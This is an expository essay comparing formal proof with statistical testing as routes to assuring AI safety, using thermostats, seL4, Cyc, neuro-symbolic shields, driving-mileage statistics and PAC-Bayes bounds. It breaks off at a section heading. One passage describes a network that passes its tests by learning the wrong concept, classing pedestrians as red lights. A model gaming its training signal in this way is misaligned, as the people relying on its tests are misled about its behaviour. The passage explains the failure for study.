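# Statistical Learning and Logical Proof as Routes to Safe AI

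## What it means to prove an AI system safe

Engineers can gain confidence in an AI system by running it on many examples and counting how often it goes wrong, or by describing it mathematically and proving that, under that description, it never goes wrong in some particular way. How well each method works depends on how the system was built. In a *learned system*, such as a neural network, the behaviour comes from parameters that a training procedure has fitted to data. A large language model has billions of these parameters, and no person chose any of them. In a *logic-based system*, people write out the knowledge and the rules of inference as explicit logical statements. Learned systems can do far more, but it is harder to prove what they will do. This worry dates back to at least 1977. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute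 (MIRI), quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden asking that year for AI programs that are "intelligible and explicit".

The mathematical route, *formal verification*, means proving that a model of a system meets a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. A household device can show how much such a proof depends on the model.

### Two thermostats

RWTH Aachen's *Thermostat with controller* is a small test problem for verification software. A room starts at 20 °C with the heater on. The controller switches the heater off when the temperature rises above 23 °C, switches it on when the temperature falls below 18 °C, and otherwise does not change the heater's state. The specification is that the room stays between 16 °C and 24 °C.

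A simplified proof assumes that the controller reads the thermometer at regular intervals, that the temperature never moves by more than one degree between readings, and that the room warms whenever the heater is on and cools whenever it is off. Under these assumptions, any reading between 17 °C and 24 °C is followed by another in that range. If the reading is above 23 °C, the heater goes off and the room cools by at most one degree. If it is below 18 °C, the heater goes on and the room warms by at most one degree. If it is from 18 °C to 23 °C, the heater could be on or off, but a change of at most one degree still leaves the temperature between 17 °C and 24 °C. Since the first reading is 20 °C, the room never leaves 17–24 °C, which is inside the band that the specification allows.

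This argument is deductive because its conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody had to switch the thermostat on to reach it. The proof covers an unlimited number of future readings, but only if the premises are true. *DesCert* (2022), which analyzes a similar controller, also needs a bound on how fast the temperature can change. It adds that the device can't correct a room that starts out too hot, since it can heat but not cool. On a July afternoon, when the room warms up with the heater off, one of the premises is false and the proof no longer applies.

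For a learned thermostat, take the one that Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained in a simulation of eight residential zones in Morocco. Every ten minutes a neural network takes in 84 numbers (temperatures, weather, occupants, power use) and puts out 16 heating and cooling setpoints. Nowhere in it is there a line like "off above 23 °C". The obvious way to judge it is to watch it run, and over a simulated year of 52,560 decisions it kept every zone between 20 °C and 26 °C. (A version trained with less weight on comfort had at least one zone outside the band 15.4% of the time.)

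Concluding from the clean year that next year will also be clean is induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Careful induction yields a *statistical guarantee*, a bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. The most important assumption is that the test resembles use. In this simulation, the weather came from a typical year for one Moroccan town, and the occupants came and went on a fixed timetable. A freak heatwave or a house full of guests would be a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The network might not give any warning of such a shift. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a neural network still produces an output for a physically impossible state, and is reliable only within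 the range of its training data.

### Every guarantee has an "if" in it

Stated in full, a proved claim is "if the model and the premises hold, the property holds". Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP*, a paper on the value of proofs about secure software, that a proof is a deductive statement about a model, while a claim that a real system is secure is inductive, and no proof can establish it alone. Observation therefore cannot refute a correct proof. If the room with the simple thermostat reaches 27 °C, the theorem is still true, but the real room did not fit the model or the premises.

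A test result also depends on assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided driving conditions stay the same. But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate may then no longer hold.

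Choosing between proof and testing means choosing which conditions to rely on. Murray and van Oorschot compare proof with fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing gives assurance only if the software in use never reaches a state it did not reach in the test. They think this condition is very unlikely to hold for any sizeable program, though they admit this is intuition. A proof's conditions are usually narrower statements that someone can check, such as "the temperature moves by at most a degree between readings". This is an advantage only where the conditions are easier to check than the property itself, which is plainly true for a thermostat but much less clear for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

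A single certificate can also combine the two kinds of condition. Ziadi and colleagues watched their network for a year and also proved a theorem about it. The theorem uses Lipschitz constants, which bound how much an output can change per unit of change in an input. Roughly, suppose every state the building can enter lies close to some recorded state, and the temperature that followed each recorded state was inside the comfort band by at least a buffer that allows for the gaps between recorded states. Then the temperature that follows any state is also inside the band. The buffer is 0.997 °C and the band extends 3 °C either side of its middle, so the certified margin is the difference, 2.003 °C.

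The theorem is deductive, but several of its premises rest on data. The network's Lipschitz constant is calculated from its weights, but the building's constants are the largest values found in the simulation data, so the true ones may be larger. The gaps are distances between neighbouring data points, which cannot show whether the building will ever enter a state far from all of them. The theorem also requires the recorded temperatures to lie between about 21 °C and 25 °C, whereas the paper reports only that they lay between 20 °C and 26 °C. The certificate adds to the year of testing by covering states between the recorded ones. The paper acknowledges that the certificate is only as good as the estimates and the operating conditions they cover, and the test has very nearly the same limitation.

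### The vocabulary of proof

Writing the specification is often the hard part. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, asks when an image classifier is correct. Presumably it should label dogs as dogs, but nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and with such a definition there would be little need for the network. Other properties are easy to state, such as robustness, which means that small changes to a picture should not change its label. Even for heating, people measure success in ways that do not convert into one another, so proving that a controller meets one measure would not prove that it meets another. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites one controller that stayed within 1.2 °C of its setpoints and another that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%.

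A verification program tries to determine whether a system meets a specification. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes two desirable properties of such a program. It is *sound* if the specification holds whenever the program reports that it does. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case, so that it never ends with "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist.

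Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Useful methods often give up completeness to save time. Suppose a fast method overestimates the first thermostat's range and concludes that the room stays between 15 °C and 25 °C. This is true, since the room stays between 17 °C and 24 °C, but it is too loose to prove the specification, so the method has to answer "unknown". An unsound method is worse for safety than an incomplete one, because it can claim to prove a specification that the system violates.

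The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. The best-documented example is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that keeps other programs apart) with a proof that reaches down to its C code and on some processors to the binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains to be trusted:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
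- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- The axioms of the logic are consistent, and the *proof checker*, the small program that tests each step of the proof, has done its job.

The seL4 developers think the last item is much less likely to cause trouble than the ones about hardware and low-level code. If the items on this list can be trusted, the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", as Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, put it in a passage quoted by Murray and van Oorschot. The specification must also be trusted, since no proof can show that it describes the right behavior. Many proofs about neural networks also treat the network's numbers as exact, although computers round them.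 *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this gap.

### What the proof is about

"The AI is proved safe" could refer to at least four different objects.

The narrowest subject for a proof is the network, treated as a mathematical function. Here a specification takes the form "if the input lies in set X, the output lies in set Y" and doesn't cover what happens next. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) proved a specification of this kind for another learned thermostat after converting it into a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions that ends in a setpoint. They required the setpoint to be above the room's temperature when the room is too cold and below it when the room is too warm. They found that 88 of the 1,646 endpoints in the tree for Tucson, Arizona, broke the rule for cold rooms, and corrected them. The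 tree for Pittsburgh had no such endpoints.

A proof about the function doesn't establish whether the room is ever comfortable, because that depends on how the controller, the heater and the room act on one another over time. Liu and colleagues leave such closed loops out of their survey of network verification, and Bollig describes them as particularly challenging because the specification has to cover time as well as numbers ("if the temperature passes this threshold, it soon comes back"). An and colleagues proved a property about the direction of the setpoint, but they only estimated how the temperature behaves, which presumably matters more to the occupants. They sampled the closed loop using a learned model of the building and estimated that a comfortable room stays comfortable with a probability of about 95% in both cities.

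A learned system may also write a program, and the proof can then be about the program. If a language model wrote the code for the simple thermostat, the earlier proof would cover that code without anyone needing to know anything about the model. Specifications for programs usually consist of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the results. They can be too weak. For example, a function meant to return the larger of two numbers meets the postcondition "the result is at least as large as each input" even if it returns a million whenever the inputs are small. *SpecRL* (2026) calls a specification "complete" when it rules out everything the program cannot do, and "sound" when it allows everything the program can do. These senses differ from the ones above, which describe verification methods.

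The broadest claims are about effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about a system's inputs and outputs from specifications about inputs and outcomes. The second kind needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the thermostat, a few facts about heat are enough. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, someone would have to define harm, and the model would have to predict what people do with the advice and how that affects them.

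### Building the AI from logic, or demanding a proof from it

People who want proofs of AI safety may have either of two different proposals in mind. One is to build the AI itself out of logic, so that its reasoning is open to inspection from the start. MIRI describes a common view along these lines, that researchers should invest disproportionately in transparent methods, but doubts that 100,000 logical rules would be any easier to understand than a statistical model of the same size. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that flawless deduction from a bad premise still gives a bad conclusion. They also note that in the expert systems of the 1980s, rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete as a set.

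The other proposal is to keep the learned system and require a proof before anyone uses the system or a particular output of it. Dalrymple and colleagues' programme, guaranteed safe AI, takes this approach and applies regardless of how the AI was made.

For example, suppose a small component sits between a learned thermostat and the heater. It turns the heater off above 23 °C, turns it on below 18 °C, and otherwise passes on the network's command. Under the same premises, the earlier proof still holds for a network of any size, because it didn't depend on the heater's state between 18 °C and 23 °C. A component like this, which checks each action at run time and replaces any that would take the system out of a proved safe region, is called a *shield*.

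Objections to one proposal often don't apply to the other. The decline of expert systems is evidence against building capable AI from hand-written rules, but it has little bearing on the shield. Huge networks are hard to analyse, which makes it hard to prove things about them but is much less of an obstacle to checking their outputs. Both proposals need a specification and a model that somebody has reason to believe. Bloomfield and Rushby, who recommend guarding learned components with shields but regard guaranteed safe AI as speculative, identify a practical limit. The thermostat's shield needs only a thermometer, but a shield for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, which in practice usually come from another learned system.

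## Why learned systems are more capable and harder to verify

The pedestrian detector in a self-driving car is a learned system because nobody knows how to write a good one by hand. Engineers who need a proof would use a component they could prove things about if it worked as well as a learned one, but for most of what people now want from AI, it doesn't. Some safety engineers have argued that people should use logic for dangerous jobs even where it is the weaker method.

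### The case for transparent methods

MIRI's 2013 overview, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in August of that year, collects this argument from several older sources. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI methods that perform best are usually the hardest for people to interpret.
2. When people can inspect how a system works, they can check it in ways that testing alone does not allow.
3. Logic-based systems are open to this kind of inspection.
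4. Where a failure can be serious and irreversible, reliability matters more than capability.

The conclusion, which Muehlhauser reports without endorsing, is that safety-critical AI should favour logic-based methods.

In a study of machine learning in safety-related applications, Nusser (2009) reports that neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. Experts distrust a black box even when it is very accurate on the available data, because they can't feasibly prove that it will do well on every possible input. Galliers (1988) argues for logic because each axiom is explicit and has one precise meaning, so a reader can look for contradictions. In ordinary program code, by contrast, the properties of interacting agents are often implicit in the whole, and nobody can isolate what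 one part contributes. Fox (1993) looks to older branches of engineering, whose design theories let people predict how something will fail before they build it.

A commenter in the online discussion of MIRI's overview gave a small example of what inspection adds. Quicksort is a standard program for sorting lists, and a test on 1,000 large random lists will probably show that it is fast. But on a few rare lists its running time grows with the square of the list's length, and an attacker who has read the program can construct one. (Another commenter replied that any serious tester would have tried such lists.)

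Most of this is expert judgment, not measurement. The overview supports the trade-off partly with a graph of a handful of methods, which Muehlhauser admits is a tiny sample. Fox also warned that formal design methods were practical only for fairly modest applications, and that their guarantees were only as good as the designer's ability to foresee hazards. Even in CICS, a system often cited as a major success for formal methods, IBM applied them to only about a tenth of the code.

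### The price of writing knowledge down

Logic-based AI has received substantial funding over several decades. One of its commercial successes was XCON, an expert system (a program that applies if-then rules taken from specialists) that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. XCON worked satisfactorily but was hard to keep up to date, and the company designed a new rule language to make that easier. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week, so a proof about the whole rule set would have been out of date within days.

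XCON covered only one company's products, while Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was meant to hold common sense in general. His staff took a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" and asked how a reader knows whose head it is. The reader has to know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff generalized the first fact as far as it stayed true by default ("animals have heads"), wrote it in logic, and went on to the next. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) estimates that the project produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions and took 2,000 person-years. Hiring more people didn't help much, since larger teams generally got less done in total.

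Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence. It is hard to say how much of this failure is due to logic itself. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which favours a logical approach, suggests that Cyc may have had little influence because it was a closed system. That could explain why other researchers ignored it, but not why its own staff had so little to show after forty years.

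Cyc also had trouble with deduction, which should have been its strength. Its language could express statements about what one government wants another to believe, but reasoning in such an expressive language is very slow. Cyc therefore used more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one type of problem, with a general theorem prover as the last resort. Lenat reports that more than a million queries in a row had reached the theorem prover and timed out. His team switched it off about ten years before he wrote this, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. Trusting Cyc's conclusions would therefore have required trusting the specialised reasoners too.

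Cyc's conclusions could be wrong even when every step was valid, because they could rest on rules that are true only by default. Lenat and Marcus give the example of inferring that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The argument assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction using rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". Because these rules have exceptions, Lenat and Marcus describe the result as a strong argument and not a proof. Small doubts add up over a long chain. If an argument relied on 100 independent rules and each held 99% of the time, the chance that all of them held would be about 37%. Cyc kept a complete record of its steps, which helped a person who found a wrong answer look up which premise had failed but could not guarantee in advance that an answer was right.

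### Things nobody can write rules for

Common sense took a lot of work to write down, but perception is harder still because people can't readily put it into words. Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski on the early vision programs, which worked in a "blocks world" where every object was a rectangular solid, all the paint was identical and the lighting never changed. They failed on real scenes, with complicated shapes and uncontrolled light. Hand-written systems became known for this brittleness, working in conditions their designers had foreseen and failing abruptly in others.

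Suppose a programmer tries to write a rule for recognizing a pedestrian. "An upright shape with two legs, moving at walking pace" leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a parked car. The programmer can add rules for these cases, but the deeper problem is that the rules refer to legs, while a camera delivers only brightness values. Somebody also has to define a leg in terms of those values, in every kind of trousers and weather. Training avoids this problem because people only have to label pictures, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its answers match the labels.

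Belle defends logic by pointing out that modern logics can express probabilities and real-valued quantities as well as truth and falsehood. This answers the objection that logic can't cope with uncertainty, but it doesn't explain how to define a concept such as a leg.

### Why a trained network resists proof

Training produces a pedestrian detector without anyone having to specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is also much of why it is so hard to prove the detector correct.

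People usually verify a large program by proving that each component does its job, and then that the components together meet the specification. A neural network isn't built from such components. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats this through many layers. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the overall error, without reserving any weight for a single purpose. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for weights that a person can explain one at a time. It found many in transformers (the type of network behind language models) whose training had forced most weights to zero, but far fewer in ordinary, dense ones.

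Even with a complete list of the network's parts, a verifier would still need a specification to prove. A pedestrian is no easier to define mathematically than the dog in Bollig's example, so verifiers usually specify robustness instead. Such a specification can require that no small change to any of 10,000 test photographs alters the network's answer, but it doesn't constrain the answer for a photograph unlike any of those.

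The remaining obstacle is the size of the networks. Many use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The arithmetic is simple in either case, so a proof could in principle check every combination of cases. But a network with 300 of these units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs rule out most combinations without checking each one, but verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

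Of these obstacles, only the lack of parts with known purposes comes from learning itself. A hand-written pedestrian detector would be just as hard to specify, and any system that contained as much information as a learned one would be enormous. The case for logic therefore depends heavily on whether a very large set of rules would still divide into parts with known purposes.

### Are 100,000 rules any clearer?

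In his overview, Muehlhauser granted that a logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes (a graph of variables linked by probabilities, not a neural network), but he questioned whether this advantage would survive in larger systems. He wrote that people can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a statement X, which they can't always do with the rules. A commenter objected that the query only helps if a node represents what we mean by X, and that people can at least check what the rules prove about X.

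Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, thinks that most of the apparent clarity of logical and probabilistic models comes from their labels. He takes a textbook model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. If someone replaces "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, every calculation comes out the same, but the reader can no longer tell what the variables represent. The mathematics doesn't connect the variable to real rain, and checking that connection is as hard as finding out what a neuron responds to. This matters for proof because a theorem about a variable named "pedestrian" is a theorem about pedestrians only if the variable tracks them.

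One respondent to Wentworth accepts his point but considers his title too strong. A model that needs 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000 for the same job, but a model that needs a trillion is no easier to understand than one that needs a quadrillion. This seems right, and it limits the case for logic to jobs that a small model can do.

1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that a general AI could not be a small model, because the opacity comes from the subject matter. Any model that predicted all human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent most of what people write about, whatever its design. 1a3orn calls this "deeply obvious" and doesn't try to prove it. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, comes closer to a proof by citing Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a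 certain complexity must itself be about as complex. Wyeth, who labels his essay intuitive speculation, expects that a short, elegant program for intelligence is possible but would look like noise after enough learning. He also doubts that elegance would make the program safe, since a person can understand a learning algorithm perfectly without knowing what the trained result will aim for.

Legg's theorem limits how small a capable predictor can be, but not how its contents are arranged. An encyclopedia, for example, is in alphabetical order even though it is very complex. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that a capable AI could be tiny and readable, but it doesn't rule out a huge one with parts that people can identify.

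### A learner that writes rules

*Inductive logic programming* is an attempt to combine learning with readable parts. The learner receives positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, all as logical statements, and searches for rules that imply the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Given a list of parents and their children, and a few examples of grandparents, it can find the rule that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) says that such systems can often learn from a single example, whereas deep learning is notorious for needing many, and that people can easily read the rules they learn.

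This kind of machine learning is attractive for safety engineering. An engineer can add a required property to the background knowledge, and the learner then searches only for rules consistent with it, although some versions built to tolerate noisy data can still violate it. To verify a learned program, the engineer can add the negation of the desired property and search for a contradiction, as Cyc did in the smiling example. If the background knowledge includes the rules that nobody is their own ancestor and that grandparents are ancestors, then assuming that someone is their own grandparent soon leads to a contradiction. An engineer can also delete a wrong rule more cleanly than anyone can remove a learned error from a neural network.

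Even for logic programs, verification is NP-hard in the worst case. It is easier in practice because the programs are small and the properties are simple. Learning these programs is also only partly robust. Renaming the symbols or repeating an example doesn't change the resulting program, but changing one example from positive to negative can produce a completely different one.

The larger difficulty is that inductive logic programming needs data that is already in symbols. It can learn what a grandparent is from a list of parents and their children, but not from family photographs. Its safety advantages therefore apply only after a person or another learned system has described the world in symbols. It also lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks, and deep learning has replaced it in areas such as chemistry and protein structure, where it once did well. Part of this gap may exist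 because far fewer people work on it.

### Whether clarity has to cost accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin challenged the trade-off in 2019. She argued that when the data consists of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, simple models that people can read often predict about as well as complicated ones, so people making high-stakes decisions should use the simple ones. The learned thermostat that An and colleagues turned into a decision tree fits this pattern, since its inputs were temperatures and similar named quantities. The argument is harder to extend to models whose inputs are pixels or text.

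Bryon Aragam, in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, maintains that even the biggest and deepest network can have interpretability "baked in from the beginning". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) partly tested this by comparing sparse transformers with dense models that predicted text about equally well. It measured the smallest set of connections that could perform each of several simple tasks, and these sets were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. So design affects clarity, and the subject matter can't be the whole explanation, contrary to what 1a3orn's argument would suggest.

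However, forcing more weights to zero in a model of a given size made it worse at predicting text as well as easier to understand. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both prediction and interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that sparse training needs substantially more computing power, and that it is still hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Large language models have billions. The forum essay *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology* estimates that useful amounts of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Even if the true figure is much lower, a company racing against others is unlikely to accept that loss of efficiency voluntarily. An understandable circuit is also not a proof, although understanding a network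 can shorten a proof about it.

### Logic and learning combined

Few researchers now propose to build a general AI from logic alone. The current proposal is *neuro-symbolic AI*, which combines learned components with explicit rules or logical reasoning. Lenat and Marcus wanted language models and Cyc to check each other. They would treat a language model's claim as suspect if no logical argument supported it, and a deduction from Cyc as suspect if nothing like it appeared anywhere in human writing. Their examples of language models failing at simple reasoning date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but the idea of a cross-check doesn't depend on them.

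*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuro-symbolic" broadly enough to include language models that call software tools, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaProof. By that definition, many of the most capable systems are already neuro-symbolic. However, their success gives little support to the original logical programme, because the learned part handles most of what people found hard, and learned systems now lead even in theorem proving.

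The guarantees these systems offer depend on which part the logic covers. In AlphaProof, a network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and the proof checker Lean tests them, so a finished proof is correct no matter how the network arrived at it. In AlphaGo, the rules of Go exclude only illegal moves, so the system can still play a bad one. *limits to legibility* describes how AlphaGo could show a person the sequences of board positions it had considered. It could not explain the network's estimate of how promising each position was, and that estimate was the most important part of its play.

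Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress the difference between encouraging a network to follow a rule and enforcing the rule. A penalty during training only encourages, since the trained network may still break the rule if that improves its performance elsewhere, and the penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule on new inputs. A layer that checks each output can enforce the rule. For instance, Chiatti and colleagues mention methods that give zero probability to any text that would break a grammar. This guarantees only the text's form, so a correctly formatted prescription can still contain the wrong dose.

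The most serious problem that Marra and colleagues discuss is Wentworth's point about labels, as it applies to systems that learn their own symbols. Suppose a car has the rule that it must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If training rewards only correct stopping, the network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and the test results will look fine because the car stops in either case. But if the network is reused in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance will fail to stop for them, even though its rule is correct and its logic is sound. In another example, a network sees three images of handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as zero.

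People can reduce the risk by labelling the intermediate concepts, so that the network has to learn "pedestrian" separately from "red light", but this brings back much of the labour that learning was supposed to save. Combining logic with probabilities also takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation can require adding up an enormous number of cases. Some algorithms instead give certified upper and lower bounds, and keep narrowing the gap between them for as long as they run.

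Marra and colleagues point to encouraging results in structured settings. Hybrid systems have generalised from sorting short lists to sorting longer ones, from short sums to longer sums, and from a few disks to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. These tasks are far simpler than driving or conversation. Chiatti and colleagues rate systems on both reasoning and assurance, but only qualitatively, and say that proper metrics have yet to be developed. Without them, nobody can say how much capability is lost for a given increase in assurance.

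Marra and colleagues also leave open when a guarantee about one component extends to the complete system. A self-driving car's shield, for example, relies on a learned detector to locate pedestrians. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a proof about the shield does not protect that pedestrian, and the only practical way to measure the miss rate is to test the detector.

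## What statistical testing can guarantee

If a pedestrian detector finds the pedestrian in each of 30,000 scenes picked at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. The calculation uses only the number of trials. If the detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. At any higher miss rate, a test with no misses would have been less than 5% likely.

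Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has driven a million miles with no interventions. The same rule gives a failure rate below 3 per million miles at 95% confidence. They say the rate is "probably" below 1 per million, which is right, but only barely, because the confidence is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ with n = 1,000,000, or about 63%. A car that needs help once per million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time.

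One failure during the test raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have a different system, and strictly speaking the test count starts again from zero.

### The price of showing that a failure is rare

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about research at the RAND Corporation, says human drivers have 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car does at least as well takes 1.6 million miles without a crash, 3.9 million without an injury, or 275 million without a death. The RAND report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), puts the requirement for deaths and injuries at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years to drive. The highest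 figures arise because a car only slightly safer than a human driver will also kill people during the test, so engineers have to tell two similar rates apart.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a mailing list about system safety, objects that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Developers take many precautions before the first drive, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to their existing confidence. For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, but see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw raises this to 10. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance of the flaw falls below 0.1%, because a flawed car would very rarely go that far without one. But if the suspected flaw causes only 2 deaths per 100 million miles, the same record lowers its chance from 10% to about 4%. The message concedes that strong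 claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

Targets for aircraft and nuclear plants are even stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered systems whose allowed probability of failure is only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ in a mission of one to ten hours. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli's example of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission is ten times as strict. A machine that just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed.

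They looked for shortcuts and found little. One shortcut is to remove bugs one at a time and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 98% to under 0.08%. At that rate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the ten-hour target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy can support a much stronger guarantee, but only if the components fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. They suggest combining cameras, radar and lidar in a car, or using several models that each screen for malicious inputs. Butler and Finelli had earlier analyzed a system of three programs that vote on every output. If each program fails once in a million executions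 and the failures are independent, a system that votes once a second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers can't easily test for independence, since rare joint failures take as long to observe as any other rare failure. Neural networks trained on overlapping data seem even less likely to fail independently than programs written by separate teams.

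Butler and Finelli's analysis has one real exception, a system that receives few inputs in use but processes each one quickly in a test. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. Many uses of language models resemble this, since a company can run millions of test questions in parallel. The bottleneck is then judging whether each answer was acceptable, which Butler and Finelli noted can take much longer than running the program. The statistician Bev Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability people can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

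### When the data also chose the model

Most learned systems fail often enough that a test finds some failures. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case. With confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 test questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for any model and any questions. But the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so the inequality is poorly suited to rare failures. A margin of one in a million requires 1.5 trillion trials, compared with 3 million trials without a failure under the 3/n rule.

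Both rules require the model to be fixed before the test data is drawn. A model that has memorised the answers to 10,000 questions will get them all right, but its score is no evidence of how it will do on the next question. A *generalisation bound* is a limit on a model's error on new data that holds even when the model is tested on the data it learned from.

To get a bound that holds however the training procedure picks its model, a statistician divides the permitted chance of error, δ, among all possible models before seeing any data. A model h with share P(h) may break its bound with probability at most δ × P(h), so ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's formula becomes ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ). The margin is therefore wider for models with smaller shares. Statisticians often give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. If a model takes C bits to write down, its share is roughly 2⁻ᶜ, and the added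 term ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 × C.

*PAC-Bayes* theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends this from single models to random mixtures of models. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. Someone fixes a probability distribution P over models in advance, and training produces another distribution, Q. With confidence 1 − δ, and for every Q at once,

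average true error ≤ average measured error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

KL(Q‖P) is the average, over models drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as training concentrates Q on models that were unlikely under P. A limit on the average error can be calculated from P, the training data and the trained Q without understanding how the network works.

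The penalty is very large for large networks. A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 64 billion bits to write down. With 456,285 training questions, the formula gives an upper bound of about 22,000% on its error rate. Statisticians call such a bound *vacuous*, because an error rate can't exceed 100% in any case.

### How tight the bounds are for language models

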